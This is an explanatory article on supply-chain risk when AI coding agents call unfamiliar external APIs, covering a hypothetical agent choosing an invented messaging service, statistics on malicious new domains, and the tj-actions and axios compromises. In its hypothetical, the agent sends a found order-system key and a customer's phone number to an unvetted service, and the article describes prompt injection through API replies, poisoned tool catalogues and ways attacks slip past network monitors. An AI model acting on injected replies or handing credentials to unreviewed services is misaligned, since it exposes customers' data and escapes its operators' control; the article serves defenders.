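# Supply-chain risk when AI agents call new external APIs

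## How an agent comes to call an API it has never used

In computer security, supply-chain risk is the risk an organisation faces from software and services that other parties make or run. The classic case is a back door planted in a software library, which ends up in every product that uses the library. AI agents have added another case. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system built on a language model that takes in its surroundings, keeps track of a task over many turns, carries out plans and changes things outside itself through tools. Many of those tools are APIs (application programming interfaces), which are services, usually on someone else's computers, that accept requests from programs and send back answers. An API's endpoint is the network address at which it answers, made up of a host, a port and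 often a path. An agent can pick an endpoint in the middle of a task and send data or credentials there within seconds, even if nobody in the organisation has heard of the service.

### One call, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to add a feature that texts customers when their parcel leaves the warehouse. The agent can edit the shop's code, search the web and run commands. The developer doesn't name a messaging service, so the agent has to choose one.

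Some evidence on how agents choose a service comes from the research group Amplifying, which gave two coding agents the same open-ended requests. For text messages and push notifications, Anthropic's Claude Code picked the messaging company Twilio in 59% of its 75 responses and wrote its own code in 16%. OpenAI's Codex, also with 75 responses, wrote its own code in 27%, picked Twilio in 25% and picked a rival, OneSignal, in 21%. *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) covers 2,430 such requests to Claude Code across 20 kinds of tool. For email, the agent chose one company, Resend, in 64 of the 102 answers with an identifiable pick. Across all the requests, 357 replies had no clear pick. In 136 of these the agent asked the user a clarifying question, and in 68 it asked for permission.

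Judging by these figures, when a user leaves the choice open, the supplier seems to depend on which agent is running. The favoured suppliers are established companies, so the figures are not evidence that agents choose dubious services. Ong and Vikati also say they cannot tell whether a favourite is better or just more common in the training data.

Suppose that this time the agent searches the web first and finds a tutorial recommending ParcelPing (an invented name), a service at the host api.parcelping.example. So far, the only data that has left the shop is the search and whatever the agent routinely sends to its model provider. The decision is recorded only in the agent's transcript, if anyone keeps it.

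The machine now sends a query to the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names, to turn the host name into a numeric address. The query reveals the name and the time, and little else. This is a defender's earliest good chance to notice the new API. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes how Sysmon, a Microsoft logging tool, can record the start of each process, each network connection and, if an administrator switches the option on, each DNS query together with the process that made it. A filter at this point can also check the domain's reputation, which is based on its past behaviour and reports about it, before any customer data goes out.

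Next the machine opens an encrypted connection. This is the first contact, meaning the first recorded connection from a given agent, job or organisation to a given destination, however old the destination is. Traffic that leaves the machine or the organisation is called egress. The server presents a certificate, which proves that whoever answers controls the name, but not who they are or what they will do with the data. Someone watching the network sees the numeric address, usually the host name, and a fingerprint of the software library that opened the connection. The fingerprint can help to tell a script from a browser.

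In its instructions, ParcelPing asks for a key to the shop's order system so that it can look up parcels itself, and the agent finds such a key in the project's settings. An API key works like a password for programs, and usually anyone who has it can use it. To test its work, the agent sends ParcelPing the key, a customer's phone number, an order number and the text of the message. The shop can cancel the key later, but that won't undo the disclosure of the phone number.

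Damage can happen at this stage, but little of it is visible on the network because encryption hides the content. The size and timing of the traffic remain visible. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) found that agents leave recognisable patterns in the volume and rhythm of their encrypted traffic. In *ANT* (2026), a dataset of 276,417 network flows labelled with what the agent was doing at the time, traffic bursts near the start of each new step. *Detecting Shadow AI* also cites a system that identifies, with an F1 score of 0.866, which agent produced a stretch of traffic. A score of 1 would mean no misses and no false matches.

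Even if the shop knew which agent was running or what sort of step it was taking, it still would not know that the request contained its order-system key. The closest this research comes to reading content is a technique that *Detecting Shadow AI* credits to Weiss and colleagues, who reconstructed 27% of chat assistants' responses from the lengths of the word fragments as they streamed. A single request to a notification service doesn't stream like that. To learn what was sent, the shop needs a record of the unencrypted request, such as the agent's log of its tool calls or one from a company proxy that decrypts and re-encrypts outgoing traffic.

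Finally, the agent adds the reply to its context, the text the model reads before choosing the next step. This exposes the agent's later behaviour to outside influence. If the reply includes an instruction to upload the full customer list to finish the set-up, the agent may well do it. This is called prompt injection, where text in material an agent reads makes it follow an outsider's instructions. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) distinguishes direct injections, which overwrite the application builder's instructions, from indirect ones, which come in through outside sources such as ParcelPing's reply.

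Encrypting the connection to ParcelPing does not protect an agent from harmful instructions in ParcelPing's own replies. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface*, contrast the "man in the middle", who tampers with the channel between two parties, with a "man in the environment", who exploits the agent's trust in the party at the other end. Against the second kind of attacker, the defender can only watch what the agent does next. *Detecting Shadow AI* gives an example rule, which flags a process that looks up the host of a language model and then starts a command shell. However, monitoring software on a laptop does not reach agents inside virtual machines or containers, or agents that run entirely in the cloud.

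### Why the call is a supply-chain matter

ParcelPing was only a name in a tutorial until the call made it a supplier to the shop. It now holds a key and a customer's number, and a feature of the shop depends on it. The shop had not signed a contract, reviewed the service or pinned a version.

If the shop had used a software package instead, it would have had a set of files with a version number. A developer can download a package, scan it, try it on an isolated machine, and then pin it, which means writing the exact version into the project, ideally with a checksum of the files, so that every later installation either gets the same bytes or fails. None of this works for an API endpoint, because the code runs on ParcelPing's machines, where the shop can't read it and ParcelPing can replace it between one request and the next. Many APIs put a version label in the path, but this commits the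 provider only to a format for requests and replies, and the code behind it can still change daily.

Yang and colleagues make the same distinction more generally. Conventional software's dependencies come from identifiable vendors and are set when developers build or deploy it, whereas an agent chooses some of its dependencies while it runs, by reasoning about text, and nobody can list them all beforehand. They use the term "runtime supplier" for an attacker who plants a web page or a tool for agents to find.

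This contrast is somewhat overstated. Many projects leave their packages unpinned, common package managers let packages run arbitrary code during installation (as Yang and colleagues point out), and developers were signing up for web services without asking the purchasing department long before agents existed. Agents probably make the process faster and leave no person who remembers making a decision. Radware's *The Invisible Supply Chain* emphasizes the second point and describes integrations that bypass procurement, security review and compliance checks. However, Radware sells protection for agents, and its example is an openly hypothetical story about a programmer who lets his agent find an invoice scanner on the open internet. The story supports the argument that this can happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often it does.

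External APIs are part of the AI supply chain. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence supply chain vulnerabilities* lists them alongside models, datasets, libraries and plugins. OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of the main security risks in web software, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025 after work with more than 100 specialists. The fourth entry is "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities", coded ASI04 (OWASP, 2025).

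*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the launch post by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), illustrates ASI04 with an exploit of an MCP server for GitHub, a site where developers keep their code. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent, often by calling other APIs, through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. According to Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, the attacker in this kind of exploit plants crafted metadata or parameters. The tool then returns output that suggests follow-up actions, and the agent treats the suggestions as guidance and carries them out on GitHub with its own credentials.

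His account of ASI04 focuses on tools, prompt packs, MCP connections and other agents. A bare API from a tutorial fits the "unverified sources" he also mentions, though not quite the examples. OWASP's separate 2025 list for language-model applications is more explicit about APIs. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) summarises that list's supply-chain entry as compromised plugins, APIs or dependencies. The ParcelPing call also falls under other entries in the agent list. A hostile reply that redirects the agent belongs under ASI01, on hijacked goals, and misuse of the key comes close to ASI03, on the abuse of identity and privilege.

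### The routes by which a new endpoint arrives

The agent found ParcelPing through a web page, which is one of six ways an agent can come to call a new API. They differ mainly in who chose the API's address, if anyone did.

- User configuration: a person types the address into a settings file. Routers, third-party services that pass an agent's requests on to a model provider, can come in this way. Radware warns of a "temporary" test endpoint for a model that ends up in the live system by mistake.
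- The model's own guess: asked for a messaging service, the model supplies a name from its training. Usually this is a big company. Occasionally the model invents an address that nobody has registered, a phantom domain, which an attacker could then register.
- Text the agent has read: Yang and colleagues imagine a travel agent program that searches for hotels in Berlin and retrieves a blog post, according to which one hotel gives a corporate discount through an external API. The blog's author needs no access to the agent.
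- A software dependency: the agent installs a package, and that package, or a further one that it pulls in, opens the connection. Agents tend to treat installation as a routine part of the job, Yang and colleagues note, so the new code may run before the agent has even used the tool it wanted.
- A tool catalogue: the agent searches a directory and takes the tool whose description best matches its task. An attacker can write a description to fit common requests and so displace the honest tool. Koi's *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10*, from another security vendor, adds look-alike names to the problem, and Chu warns that an agent can't tell a malicious MCP server from a legitimate one.
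- A change inside an approved tool: the tool keeps its name and its place in the settings, while a new version, or the server behind it, sends data somewhere else. Koi uses the slang term "rug pull" for the case where someone secretly swaps a legitimate tool for a malicious version.

A dependency or a changed tool can connect an agent to an address that neither the user nor the model chose. The transcript then shows an ordinary installation or a familiar tool name, and the new address may appear only in the network records. This seems the best reason to monitor outbound connections even when someone already reads the transcripts. An allowlist also acts on outbound connections, allowing only approved destinations regardless of where the address came from.

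### Three meanings of "new"

Suppose someone registered ParcelPing's domain eleven days before the call. It is then a newly registered domain, which typically means one registered within the last few weeks, though each study or product sets its own cut-off. The domain's age is the same for every customer. Reputation helps least here, since an eleven-day-old domain has hardly any history to judge.

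A parcel carrier that has run its website for twenty years might list an MCP server in a tool catalogue on Monday, and an agent might find it there on Wednesday. A check on domain age would correctly pass the domain, but few people would yet have used the tool or looked at what it does with their data.

The shop might instead give up on ParcelPing and move to Twilio. Twilio has an old domain and many customers, but the connection is still a first contact because the shop's agent has never connected to it before. To recognise a first contact, the shop needs a baseline, which is the set of destinations that a job or agent has normally contacted. It can learn this only from its own past runs. It also has to decide whose baseline to use, because Twilio may be new to the coding agent but familiar to the marketing department. Sotiropoulos means "new" in this sense when he advises defenders to monitor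 agents for "new communication partners".

An API can be new in one sense but not another. On the first call, ParcelPing is both newly registered and new to the agent, but by the second call only the domain is still new. If an attacker takes over an old domain, it passes a check on domain age, but the agent's first call to it still counts as a first contact unless the agent was already using that domain.

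## How often newly registered domains turn out to be malicious

ParcelPing's domain was eleven days old when the shop's agent called it. Published estimates of how many domains of that age are malicious range from about 1% to over 70%. They differ mostly because researchers define "malicious" differently and wait different lengths of time before counting. The studies cover domains in general, not just those that host APIs, so they give only a baseline risk for when the shop knows nothing else about a domain.

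### Why attackers use fresh domains

Newly registered domains are cheap, so an attacker can buy another when a security company blocks one. Interisle (2026), a consulting firm that studies domain abuse, cites research in which each dollar off the registration price was associated with 49% more malicious registrations. Interisle attributes at least 100,000 registrations under the ending .loan to FUNNULL, a criminal hosting network. About three quarters of all .loan names consisted only of digits. A year after .loan registrations began to surge, the renewal rate fell to 4.6%, from an earlier range of 40% to 70%.

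A fresh domain also has no history for a reputation system to judge, and this includes a phantom domain that an attacker has registered. Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists of harmful domains, explains in its *Domain Reputation Update* (2026) that if an attacker uses a domain straight after buying it, security companies usually learn of it only once the campaign has started. By then the campaign may be nearly over. *DarkDNS* (Sommese, Akiwate and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2020 study in which the average phishing campaign lasted 21 hours from its start to its last victim.

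Unit 42's *Newly Registered Domains*, a 2019 post by the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a domain that malware was using on 29 May 2019, the day it was registered. The domain was in effect a small API, with one path that registered newly infected machines, another that handed out tasks, and a third that received stolen information. It disappeared about four weeks later, but Unit 42 estimates that most malicious new domains last only hours or a couple of days.

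### Estimates from 1% to 70%

Both the lowest and the highest figure come from the same post. Unit 42 saw about 200,000 new domains a day from March to May 2019, across 1,530 top-level domains (endings such as .com), and checked how Palo Alto's own web filter had classified them. More than 70% were classified as malicious, suspicious or "not safe for work", compared with 7.6% of the 10,000 most popular sites in Alexa's ranking at the time.

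"Suspicious" here includes parked domains, which show only adverts or a placeholder. Many legitimate domains are parked in their first weeks. The category also includes pages with "insufficient content", and a host that serves only an API might well be classified this way, since it may have no pages for a filter to read. "Not safe for work" covers gambling and adult sites, which an employer may want to block but which pose no particular threat to an API key.

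The malicious category covered malware, phishing and command-and-control servers, which attackers use to direct infected machines. It included 1.27% of the new domains and 0.07% of the popular ones. This narrow definition gives a much smaller share of new domains but a higher ratio between the new and popular shares, about 18 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Unit 42 published in August 2019, which left less than six months for each domain's purpose to become apparent.

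Interisle used a longer observation period and broader criteria. It studied only generic top-level domains, such as .com and .top, and excluded country endings. Of the 84,961,989 such domains registered in 2025, 8,496,811 (10%) had appeared by 18 May 2026 on at least one of eight blocklists or, in some cases, on lists from criminal investigations and court cases. That date was between four and a half and sixteen and a half months after registration, depending on the domain. The blocklists cover malware and phishing, but also scams, fake shops and much else.

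A blocklisted domain might belong to an innocent owner whose site was hacked. Interisle therefore counts a blocklisted domain as maliciously registered if, for example, it was listed within 90 days of registration, its name imitates a brand or contains a lure such as "login", or it clearly belongs to a batch registered by one party. About 98% of the blocklisted domains counted as maliciously registered.

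Interisle reaches its higher estimate, 20%, in two further steps. The first is to allow for late listings. Blocklists added another 2.32 million domains registered in 2024 during the second half of 2025, so Interisle expects them to add about 2% more of the 2025 domains by December 2026, bringing the total to 12%, or 10.1 million. Interisle attributes the late listings to criminals who leave domains unused for months, though slow detection would produce the same pattern in the data.

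The second step allows for malicious domains that the blocklists miss. It relies on *Detecting Malicious Domain Registration Batches*, a paper by Cheadle, Gañán and colleagues at ICANN, the body that oversees generic domains. They grouped registrations by creation time, registrar (the company that sold the domain) and nameserver (the machine that answers DNS queries for it). For every three blocklisted domains, they found two unlisted ones in the same groups. Interisle therefore adds two thirds to its 10.1 million, which gives 16.8 million, or 20%.

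This assumes that the neighbouring domains are malicious too, and that the ratio holds across the market. When Interisle examined every record by hand in four top-level domains, it found 38% to 63% more domains, which is less than the two thirds it applies everywhere. At 38%, the total would be about 16%. But those figures may be low, because blocklists had already caught a large share of the bad domains in some of the four, leaving fewer to find, and because Cheadle and colleagues excluded batches of more than 1,000. Blocklists also miss many malicious domains. Of the more than 332,000 domains the FBI found on FUNNULL's infrastructure and published, only 56.6% ever reached the lists Interisle follows. The 20% seems a fair guess, but it's much less certain than the 10%.

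Even the 10% figure is based on blocklist listings. According to CircleID, an industry site, members of ICANN's technology office have responded that such estimates depend on the definition of abuse, the standard of evidence and the method, and have warned against treating every blocklisted domain as proven abuse. The choice of blocklists also matters a great deal. For November 2025, the NetBeacon Institute, which uses fewer lists, reported 28,076 phishing domains, while Interisle reported 299,369. Both counted phishing, so a broader definition of abuse can't explain the gap.

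Some security companies give figures higher than Interisle's minimum estimate. Interisle reports that Infoblox classed 25.1% of 100.8 million newly observed domains in 2025 as malicious or suspicious. Domain Name Wire (2026), a trade publication, cites a similar estimate from the data company WhoisXML API, about a quarter of new registrations. These companies can label a domain based on their own signals before anyone has confirmed harm, so such labels are partly predictions. Unit 42's *Detecting Emerging Network Threats From Newly Observed Domains* (2022) reports how similar predictions turned out. Its detector flagged about 2,300 domains a day, and 30 days later Palo Alto or another security company had confirmed 37% of them as malicious, though the rest may include malicious domains that nobody caught.

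A "newly observed" domain is one to which a company's sensors have just detected traffic for the first time, whatever its registration date. Unit 42 counted 2.6 million such domains a day in 2022, while Infoblox's total for 2025 works out at about 276,000 a day, so the two companies are almost certainly counting different things.

For a generic domain registered in 2025, one in ten is a reasonable starting figure if "malicious" includes scams and spam, and somewhat less if the shop cares only about malware and phishing. Rates vary widely by top-level domain and registrar. Interisle found that blocklists had flagged 4.9% of new .com domains, 34.6% under .top and 62.8% under .mobi. Cheap, fast-growing top-level domains don't always have high rates, since only 3.8% of the 7.2 million new .xyz domains were listed. Among registrars, the figure was 4.7% at GoDaddy, the largest, and 87.6% at NICENIC.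 If ParcelPing had bought its domain from NICENIC, that would be much stronger evidence of risk than the domain being eleven days old.

### How many malicious domains are new

*A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) starts instead from domains already known to be malicious and measures how old they were. It covers 1,520,050 domains that were first recorded between January and May 2026 by VirusTotal, a service that checks files and addresses with many security scanners, and that at least five scanners had flagged. The study classifies 89.3% of these as created by attackers and the rest as legitimate domains that attackers had compromised.

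Creation dates were available for 1,158,280 of the attackers' domains. When VirusTotal first recorded them, 7.4% were at most a day old and 29.9% were at most a week old. The median age was 60 days, and 10% were older than 403 days.

The 29.9% is the share of malicious domains that are new. The shop needs the share of new domains that are malicious, which can be much lower because so many new domains are harmless. The 29.9% comes to about 346,000 domains over five months. Spamhaus counted 46.9 million new domains in the six months to March 2026, or about 39 million in five months at the same rate. By this rough calculation, fewer than 1% of new domains reached VirusTotal within a week of registration and went on to collect five flags.

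The calculation combines two sources whose periods only partly overlap, and VirusTotal misses some malicious domains, so the true share of malicious domains among week-old ones is higher. But a defender still has to start from the share of new domains that are malicious to estimate how many alerts about new domains will be true. DNSFilter's *The Risks and Dangers of New Domains* makes the same point, even though the company sells the blocking of new domains. It warns that even if 80% of phishing domains are new, far fewer than 80% of new domains are used for phishing.

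Spamhaus detected 2.15 million malicious or suspicious domains in the same six months, but that count includes older domains. Dividing it by the 46.9 million new domains gives 4.6%, which therefore isn't the share of new domains that were malicious or suspicious.

### How a filter learns a domain's age

The direct way to find a domain's age is to look up its registration record, which normally gives a creation date. But Mashood and Nabeel had no usable date for about a tenth of their domains, and the registries for some country endings don't publish creation dates at all. Unit 42's 2022 post cites .tk and .ga, which both offered free registration at the time. A rule based on age therefore needs a second rule for domains of unknown age.

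Filters that would rather have a ready-made list can assemble one from three kinds of data:

- Zone files: each registry, the operator of a top-level domain, keeps a list of the active names under it. ICANN arranges access to daily copies for generic domains. Most country registries don't take part.
- Certificate logs: issuers record new certificates for encrypted connections in public logs. A domain with no certificate doesn't show up.
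- Passive DNS: companies collect records of DNS queries from many networks. A domain becomes visible when somebody looks it up, which may be long after registration.

From November 2023 to January 2024, Sommese and colleagues watched the certificate logs for domains missing from the latest zone files, to measure how much time the logs save. They caught 42% of new domains before the zone file listed them, and half of these within 45 minutes of registration. The other 58% had no certificate that early.

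At least 1% of the new domains in the logs never appeared in a daily zone file, because they were registered and deleted between two copies. The researchers confirmed 42,358 such cases, and over half were gone within six hours. Registrars probably made some of these deletions to stop fraud, since a registrar that spots a stolen credit card will remove the domain at once. The real number must be higher, because the researchers' method found only a third of the short-lived domains in the complete records of one European country's registry.

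A customer of a filtering product usually gets the information later than this. DNSFilter's internal research found that domains appeared in a feed an average of just over ten days after registration, with a long tail of slower cases. The company doesn't specify whether it means feeds of new domains or feeds of known threats, and it is careless with at least one other number (it puts new registrations at a million a month, while Spamhaus puts them at 7.8 million). If the ten-day average is right, though, ParcelPing's domain would have appeared in a typical feed only about a day before the agent called it.

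### What blocking by age costs

Because new domains have little or no reputation data at first, a filter can refuse every domain below a certain age, which gives blocklists time to add the malicious ones. The recommended periods vary widely. Spamhaus keeps new domains on its "zero reputation" list for 24 hours. DNSFilter offers two categories, one of about 24 hours and one of 30 days, and the longer one also includes recently transferred domains. Palo Alto advises its customers to block new domains for 32 days, according to another Unit 42 post, *Strategically Aged Domain Detection* (Liu, Li and Xu, 2021). At eleven days old, ParcelPing would be blocked only by the 30-day and 32-day rules.

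Blocking domains for the first 24 hours after registration causes almost no disruption, since few honest owners have a service running by then, as Spamhaus points out. But it also stops few attacks, because only 7.4% of the attackers' domains in Mashood and Nabeel's data were less than 24 hours old when they first appeared on VirusTotal. A 30-day block would have covered between 30% and 50%. Both figures probably understate the benefit, because an attack can begin before anyone submits the domain to VirusTotal.

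The longer block affects many more legitimate domains. At the 2025 rate of registration, about 7 million generic domains are less than 30 days old at any time. If 10% to 20% of them are malicious, the block also covers roughly 6 million that aren't. DNSFilter acknowledges this but argues that users rarely need such a domain unless they know about it in advance, in which case an administrator can allowlist it. Otherwise, it says, they can wait or get what they need elsewhere.

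That reply was written with people in mind and only partly applies to agents. An agent can find ParcelPing and try to call it within the same minute, with no administrator involved, so nobody has the advance knowledge that DNSFilter relies on. But an agent can easily go "somewhere else". If the call fails, it can return to its search results and use Twilio. The shop loses very little, but ParcelPing loses a customer without knowing it. If enough companies block by age, a new API provider will struggle to get any traffic in its first month.

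An honest provider can get round this by registering its domain a few months before launch. So can an attacker.

### Domains left to age

The best-known example comes from the SolarWinds attack, in which the attackers hid a trojan called SUNBURST in updates to the company's network software. The trojan received commands from the domain avsvmcloud.com. Liu and colleagues report that the attackers registered the domain in 2018 and that it was almost idle for two years before heavy traffic began in March 2020. A 32-day block would have expired long before the traffic increased.

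The trojan also used the domain to send out data. It encoded the victim's identity, including the organisation's domain name and the state of its security software, in the host name it looked up, so the DNS query carried this information before the machine opened a connection. An ordinary lookup of ParcelPing's host reveals far less.

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in two domains used by the phone spyware Pegasus. The domains were registered in 2019 and received about 15 DNS requests a day until July 2021, when traffic rose 56-fold in a day.

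It is unclear how often attackers hold domains for a long time before using them. In Unit 42's 2022 data, malicious domains began to carry traffic 5.57 days after registration on average, and only 152 had waited more than a year, which suggests that long waits are rare. But these figures include only the domains that were detected. Mashood and Nabeel can't settle the question either, because they class any domain three or more years old as compromised, so their figures for attackers' own domains would exclude any that had been held that long.

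Defenders watch for dormant domains that suddenly become active. Liu and colleagues argue that legitimate services tend to grow gradually, so a burst of traffic after months of quiet is worth investigating. Their system ranks domains by DNS query volume and flags those that jump from the bottom 75% to the top 5% within a short time. In September 2021, it found about 26,000 such domains a day.

Of these awakened domains, 3.8% were malicious, which Liu and colleagues present as three times the rate for newly registered domains. The comparison is shaky because the 2019 figure for new domains, 1.27%, covered only malware, phishing and command-and-control, while the 3.8% also includes unwanted software and anything that a single VirusTotal scanner had flagged. On the broad measure that includes parked and adult sites, the rate for awakened domains is much lower than for new ones, at about 25%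 against more than 70%. A burst of traffic is at most a reason to investigate. Liu and colleagues narrowed the list to about two suspicious domains a day by searching for large numbers of machine-generated host names like SUNBURST's.

This works when an attack is big enough to show up in data from many networks. If one agent sends one API key to a three-year-old domain with little traffic, there is no burst to detect. The call may still stand out because the network has never contacted that domain before, which was presumably also true of the trojan's first query to avsvmcloud.com on almost every network it reached.

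## How an unfamiliar destination exposed the tj-actions compromise

In March 2025 a monitoring tool drew attention to the tj-actions compromise because a build job had contacted a host that was not in its baseline. A build job is a script that runs automatically when developers change their code, usually to test it or package it for release. No AI agent took part in the attack or its discovery, but the same kind of attack could reach a coding agent. Like a build job, a coding agent that installs a package runs code from outside suppliers on a machine that holds keys and passwords.

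### From one stolen token to 23,000 repositories

GitHub runs build jobs for its users through GitHub Actions. Developers assemble these jobs partly from ready-made components, called actions, that other people maintain. One action, tj-actions/changed-files, lists the files that a proposed change modifies. More than 23,000 repositories (code projects) used it.

The attacker reached tj-actions through two other projects. *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, a Unit 42 investigation by Gil, Hahami and colleagues, traces the attack to a maintainer of SpotBugs, a tool that looks for bugs in Java programs. In November 2024 the maintainer stored a personal access token, which works like a password for a GitHub account, in a project's build settings. Eight days later the attacker submitted a code change that made the build leak the token, then left the token unused for three months.

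On 11 March 2025 the attacker used that token to enter a second SpotBugs project and steal the token of a maintainer of reviewdog, a separate family of actions. The attacker then altered a reviewdog action, and the altered version stayed in place for just under two hours. The build jobs of tj-actions happened to depend on that action, and when one of them ran, it leaked a token that could be used to change tj-actions.

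The first target was agentkit, a toolkit that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase publishes for building AI agents. At 15:10 UTC on 14 March, agentkit's build job ran a malicious version of changed-files written specifically for agentkit and leaked a token with write access to the project. An outside researcher warned Coinbase, and a maintainer removed the job at 16:37. Coinbase told Gil and colleagues that the attack did no damage.

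Twenty minutes later the attacker targeted everyone else. *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised* (Esler, 2025), a notice to a security mailing list, reports that the attacker altered all 361 versions at 16:57:45 UTC. This was possible because a version label on GitHub is a tag, which a project's owner can move from one state of the code to another. Developers who had specified an old version, believing it was pinned, now got the attacker's code. Specifying the exact commit by its hash, an identifier computed from the code itself, would have prevented this.

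When a job ran the altered action on Linux, four things happened:

1. The program curl downloaded a script from gist.githubusercontent.com, the host from which GitHub serves "gists", small files that any user can publish.
2. The script found the process that runs the job, which holds the job's secrets in readable form, and copied its memory.
3. A filter picked out the entries marked as secrets and encoded them twice, presumably to get past GitHub's masking of secrets in logs.
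4. The action printed the result in the build log.

CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists access keys, GitHub tokens and private encryption keys among the secrets at risk. If the repository was public, anyone could read them in the log. Infosecurity Magazine's *Tj-actions Supply Chain Attack Traced Back to Single GitHub Token Compromise* puts the number of affected repositories at 218, far below 23,000. This is probably partly because secrets leaked only if a job ran while the tags pointed to the malicious code, and outsiders could read only the logs of public repositories.

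### What the monitor compared

StepSecurity, which sells security tools for build jobs, makes a monitor called Harden-Runner. *Harden-Runner detection* (Sharma, 2025), the company's own account, reports that the monitor flagged an unexpected connection to gist.githubusercontent.com, which led to the discovery of the compromise. That connection was the script download in step 1. Sharma found no evidence that the malicious code sent the secrets to any outside address.

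Harden-Runner keeps a separate baseline for each job. On each run, it records the job's outbound connections, along with the program and step that made each one. If later runs keep producing the same destinations, Harden-Runner marks the baseline as stable and from then on raises an alert for any destination outside it. According to *Detections*, StepSecurity's documentation for the product, jobs don't raise these alerts while their baselines are still forming, because almost every destination would count as new.

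In "audit" mode, the monitor reports a call to an unfamiliar destination but doesn't stop it unless the destination is on the company's list of known malicious addresses. In "block" mode, it stops calls to any destination that isn't on the job's allowlist.

StepSecurity's *CI/CD Security*, a sales page, recreates the alert from the actual run. In one step, a program from the version-control tool git made a normal connection to github.com. In the step called "Get changed files", curl connected to gist.githubusercontent.com, which had never appeared in that job's baseline. Recording the step and the program helps an investigator, because a component that lists changed files has little reason to download a script.

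This method suits build jobs because a typical job runs the same steps each time, often many times a day, and fetches its dependencies from the same few hosts. After a number of runs, the monitor has probably recorded nearly every host the job normally contacts.

The method is weaker for a new job. On 7 March, only a week before the attack, Coinbase created the agentkit job that used changed-files. A monitor of this kind might still have been building its baseline for that job on 14 March, in which case it would not have raised an alert. Detection is harder still when a malicious component is present from a job's first run, because the attacker's address can become part of the baseline.

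A general-purpose coding agent may never have a stable baseline. The shop's developer asks it to add text messaging on Monday and currency conversion on Tuesday, and each request can lead it to contact several legitimate services for the first time. A monitor that waits for its list of known destinations to settle may never start flagging new ones, while one that doesn't wait will flag Twilio as readily as ParcelPing.

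A baseline of normal network destinations better suits agents with one narrow, recurring task. An agent that only reviews proposed code changes, and can't browse the web, might contact much the same hosts every day. Some of these agents already run inside build jobs, and StepSecurity advertises that its baselines can find them by their calls to hosts such as api.anthropic.com.

### How good the evidence for the alert is

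Independent accounts leave little doubt about the attack itself, but there is less evidence for how it was discovered. Gil and colleagues credit StepSecurity with the detection, as does *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3*, an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV that names the call to gist.githubusercontent.com. Both probably rely on StepSecurity's own report, since outsiders couldn't see the original alert. StepSecurity did rerun the compromised action in a public test repository with the monitor switched on, and the monitor recorded the download, which confirms that it could detect the call.

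The speed of detection is harder to establish. Sharma puts the start of the incident at around 16:00 UTC and the confirmation that most versions were compromised at 17:00. But the attacker moved the tags at 16:57:45, which would have left StepSecurity about two minutes to notice the alert, investigate it and check the versions. At least one of these times is presumably rounded or wrong. The company's claim that it flagged the call "in real time" is plausible, but we can't tell from it how long people took to understand the alert.

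The warning came too late to prevent the first exposure for most users. GitHub removed the action at 14:00 on 15 March, about 21 hours after the attacker moved the tags, and restored a clean copy eight hours later.

### An old domain with a good reputation

GitHub had owned githubusercontent.com for years, and a large part of the software industry downloads files from it. A rule that blocks domains younger than 30 days would have let the call through, as would any sensible reputation check. GitHub lets anyone publish a file on githubusercontent.com, so the attacker didn't need to register a domain or wait for one to age.

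An allowlist could also have failed to block the malicious download. GitHub's published list of the addresses its services use includes the wildcard *.githubusercontent.com, which covers every host under that domain. An administrator who copied the list would have approved the download in advance. The baseline caught it because it recorded full host names, and this job had used other GitHub hosts but not the one that served the download.

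If a job regularly downloaded gists for legitimate reasons, its baseline would already have included the host. A monitor would then have to check the path, which shows whose gist the job is fetching, to catch the attack. Harden-Runner can log the method, host and path of encrypted web requests, but a baseline of paths would change far more often than a baseline of hosts.

The attacker could also have easily avoided the download by including the script, which was short, in the malicious action's own code. The action would then have read the same memory and printed the same secrets in the log without contacting any unfamiliar host. The network alert depended on the attacker's choice to download the script, and the next attacker may well choose differently.

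StepSecurity now has other detections that cover this. One flags any program that reads the memory of the process running the job, which this technique requires wherever the script comes from. The company argues that false alarms are rare because legitimate jobs have no reason to read that memory. Another flags version tags that point to code outside a project's main line of development, as the altered tags did. Some legitimate projects also trigger it when they build a release on a temporary branch and then delete the branch.

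### Axios: a domain eight hours old

A year later, attackers compromised two other widely used pieces of software, this time sending traffic to newly registered domains. One was axios, a JavaScript library for making web requests, with more than 100 million downloads a week from npm, the main catalogue of JavaScript packages. *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2026) describes how the attacker impersonated a company founder, invited an axios maintainer to a convincing fake workspace, and got him to install a supposed update during a video call. It was a remote access trojan, malware that lets an outsider control a machine.

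On 31 March 2026, the attacker published two malicious versions of axios, the first at 00:21 UTC. The attacker left the library's own code unchanged and only added a dependency called plain-crypto-js, whose installation script contacted sfrclak.com and downloaded another trojan. npm removed the malicious versions after about three hours.

According to Meenakshi S L and Raj (2026), in *Axios compromised*, the attacker registered sfrclak.com at 16:03 UTC on 30 March, 8 hours and 18 minutes before the first bad version appeared. Even a rule that blocks domains for only their first 24 hours would have covered it, unless the filter relied on a list that takes days to include new domains.

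The attacker published a harmless version of plain-crypto-js about 18 hours before the first malicious axios release, so that security scanners wouldn't see a brand-new package. The malware also included the text "packages.npm.org" in its requests to make them look like ordinary npm traffic in a log. The requests still went to a destination that was both new and unfamiliar.

StepSecurity reports that its monitor flagged sfrclak.com during a build of Backstage, an open-source framework for developer websites, because no earlier run had contacted it. The Backstage team said that the job ran in an isolated environment and that the malicious package did not harm the project. In a test that Meenakshi S L and Raj describe, the call went out 1.1 seconds after installation began. Nobody can read an alert and stop the job in that time, so only automatic blocking would have helped.

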